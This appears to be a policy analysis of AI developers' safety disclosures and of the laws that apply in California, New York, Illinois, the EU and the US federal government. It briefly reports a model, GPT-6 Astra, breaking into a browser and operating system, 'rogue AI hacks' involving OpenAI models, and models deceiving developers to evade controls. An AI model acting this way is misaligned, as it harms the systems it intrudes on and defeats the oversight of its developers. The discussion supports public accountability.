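Developers have a stronger case for keeping filter policies secret. They can describe the broad categories they block, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity in July, but the exact wording and the level of suspicion that triggers a block are more useful to attackers. Companies can show these details to outside testers under non-disclosure agreements. In their earlier paper on access for outside testers, Charnock and colleagues propose levels of disclosure, the fullest of which includes complete internal reports, red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well safeguards work.

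Reviewers with private access can find real problems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. STREAM also gives a company credit for withholding sensitive details if a third party vouches for them. But the public then has to trust the third party, so it matters what that party can say. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several options. If a company confirmed only that a review took place, readers wouldn't learn what the reviewers found. If it instead published the reviewers' ratings and its plans to fix the problems, readers could later check whether it had kept its promises, and it would reveal no secret methods.

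Information useful to rivals often loses its value with time, so delaying its release may be enough to protect a company. Charnock and Moreno's team suggest telling auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model relates to the public ones, and everyone else a little later. Companies could publish normalised computing figures instead of exact ones to show how fast internal use is growing. These measures would reduce the commercial risk, but a company might still be embarrassed if its models turned out to work with very little supervision.

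When secrecy is necessary, a company can still disclose that it is withholding something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a public log of such decisions. Each entry would list the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the people who approved the decision and a date for reconsidering it. The full reasoning, including who might misuse the material and how, would go in a separate signed form. Outsiders could challenge the decision or object that the committee lacked independence. The log would suit OpenAI's secrecy about the browser and operating system that GPT-6 Astra broke into, since the reason for that secrecy should disappear once the makers fix the flaws.

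Standard templates help when information is missing because nobody asked for it. Earlier checklists required evaluators to fill in new forms, and few did, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a system that collects results already published elsewhere. It links each score to the exact test, subset and scoring rule used, and shows who reported the score, which details are missing and whether different testers got different results. Policymakers can read a plain-language summary, and researchers can look at the full settings.

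Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The problem is less serious than this figure suggests, because the missing detail was often a setting such as the maximum answer length, which may matter little in a simple test.

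The lack of independent checks is more serious, as only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, 52% of comparisons differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues use to flag disagreement. A reader who sees only the developer's score cannot tell whether another organisation's result would differ by that much.

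Reuel and colleagues warn that their completeness score doesn't measure rigour. A developer could fill in every field of a template for a test that measures the wrong skill. But a blank field shows readers what information to ask for, while the same omission can be hard to notice in a long system card.

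## What does the law require developers to publish?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. New York will require nearly the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires a fuller report, but developers submit it to regulators. None of these laws specifically requires a developer to publish the size of its tests or how often its filters block harmless requests.

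| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public | Safety framework, report with each new model | The same, plus a list of registered large developers | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Officials only | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Full safety and security report, incident reports |
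| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

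A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and the risks of using models internally. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This rule addresses a real problem, since Stelling and colleagues had found companies weakening their commitments between versions, often without a change log.

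Each company decides what its framework promises. Because the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own rules, companies have a reason to keep those rules vague. A company that promised to pause development at a stated test score could be sued for continuing, but saying only that it "may consider" pausing would commit it to almost nothing. Anthropic has both a compliance framework for the law and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two documents may be able to keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one.

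By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put this summary in a system card. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Readers of system cards have had to trust that the scores are right, but a large developer that misreports a bioweapons result now risks a penalty. The ban doesn't apply to most everyday safety claims, because a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A false claim about how a model responds to users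 who talk about self-harm, for example, would probably not be covered.

The definition is also narrow for cyberattacks, because it covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A developer could therefore leave attacks in which a skilled criminal steers the model out of its legally required assessment, even though these may be at least as dangerous.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, though penalties for several violations could add up. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

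### What California keeps confidential

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. Starting in January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised and combined information about incidents.

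Many serious events don't count as critical incidents. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law therefore did not cover the hacking incident involving OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

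If developers have to report only injuries and catastrophes, officials may miss the warnings that come first.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of California's publication duties but makes some useful additions. Frameworks must describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's text. The 72 hours for reporting an incident begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, so waiting for certainty doesn't extend the deadline. Large developers must register and pay for the state's oversight. The state can also add publication requirements by regulation.

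New York is still hiring staff to enforce the RAISE Act. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

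Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires independent audits of large developers. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Audits could make the other duties much more useful because auditors, unlike readers of a company's framework, can check whether the company followed it.

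OpenAI has endorsed the states' common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials in states without an AI safety law, but it wouldn't give the public any more information.

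### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission says these models come from a small number of providers. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other means.

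A company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report explains how the company identified and analysed systemic risks and what it did to reduce them.

Under the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The AI Office could therefore hold a detailed report on a model while European users have only the company's system card.

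The Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under Article 101 of the Act, a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, a much stronger incentive than anything in the American state laws.

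### Washington's private access

The US federal government has sought early access to models but has told the public little about that access. It has also opposed state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

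An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. However, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

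In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Much of what the public knows about federal testing therefore comes from the companies' own accounts, such as Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view of Fable's safeguards.

Congress could make federal testing compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up evaluations of frontier models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to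 start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Evaluators inside a company could see evidence that system cards leave out, but the public would see it only if the evaluators could publish their findings.

### What has changed in practice

The laws have probably changed little about what OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Both companies issued long system cards before 2026, and California accepts these cards as compliance. OpenAI's biology chapter has grown since then, but California requires only a summary. The models also became more capable, which is reason enough to report more tests.

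The laws should matter more for companies that published late or said little. A large developer that reported on a covered model six weeks after release, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now violate California's SB 53. But a company can comply and still disclose very little. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which included evidence from up to five months after SB 53 took effect, still gave xAI and Meta poor grades for risk assessment. Those grades measure quality, so they don't show that either company broke the law.

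Repeating the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index would be a better test. If more of the companies covered by SB 53 now published risk tests at release, but the other companies did not, that would be good evidence that the law had worked.

Outsiders can check whether a company published a report on time, but not whether it sent its confidential summaries or followed its framework internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the power to verify their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising the state on basic choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic,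 OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, which is a good argument for starting with disclosure. But disclosure rules can specify too little. The table compares the recurring gaps in developers' documents with the duties under California and New York law.

| Gap | What large developers must do | Does this close the gap? |
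|---|---|---|
| Late or missing documents | Publish by the time of release | Yes |
| Changes after release | Publish a new report if the model is "substantially modified" | Partly |
| Models used inside the company | Send risk summaries to officials | For officials only |
| The score that would have changed a decision | Describe thresholds, but not necessarily with numbers | Mostly not |
| Results with and without safeguards | Summarise results, but not necessarily both kinds | No |
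| Test size and grader accuracy | Nothing specific | No |
| Filter policies and error rates | Nothing specific | No |

Developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A new or updated filter, such as Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter, might not count because it can change what users receive without changing the model.

Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The description should help readers tell a security redaction from a commercial one. But the release report needs only summaries, so a developer can probably leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything.

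New York could fix some of this with its power to add publication requirements, starting with the number of prompts in each test and the grader's error rate.
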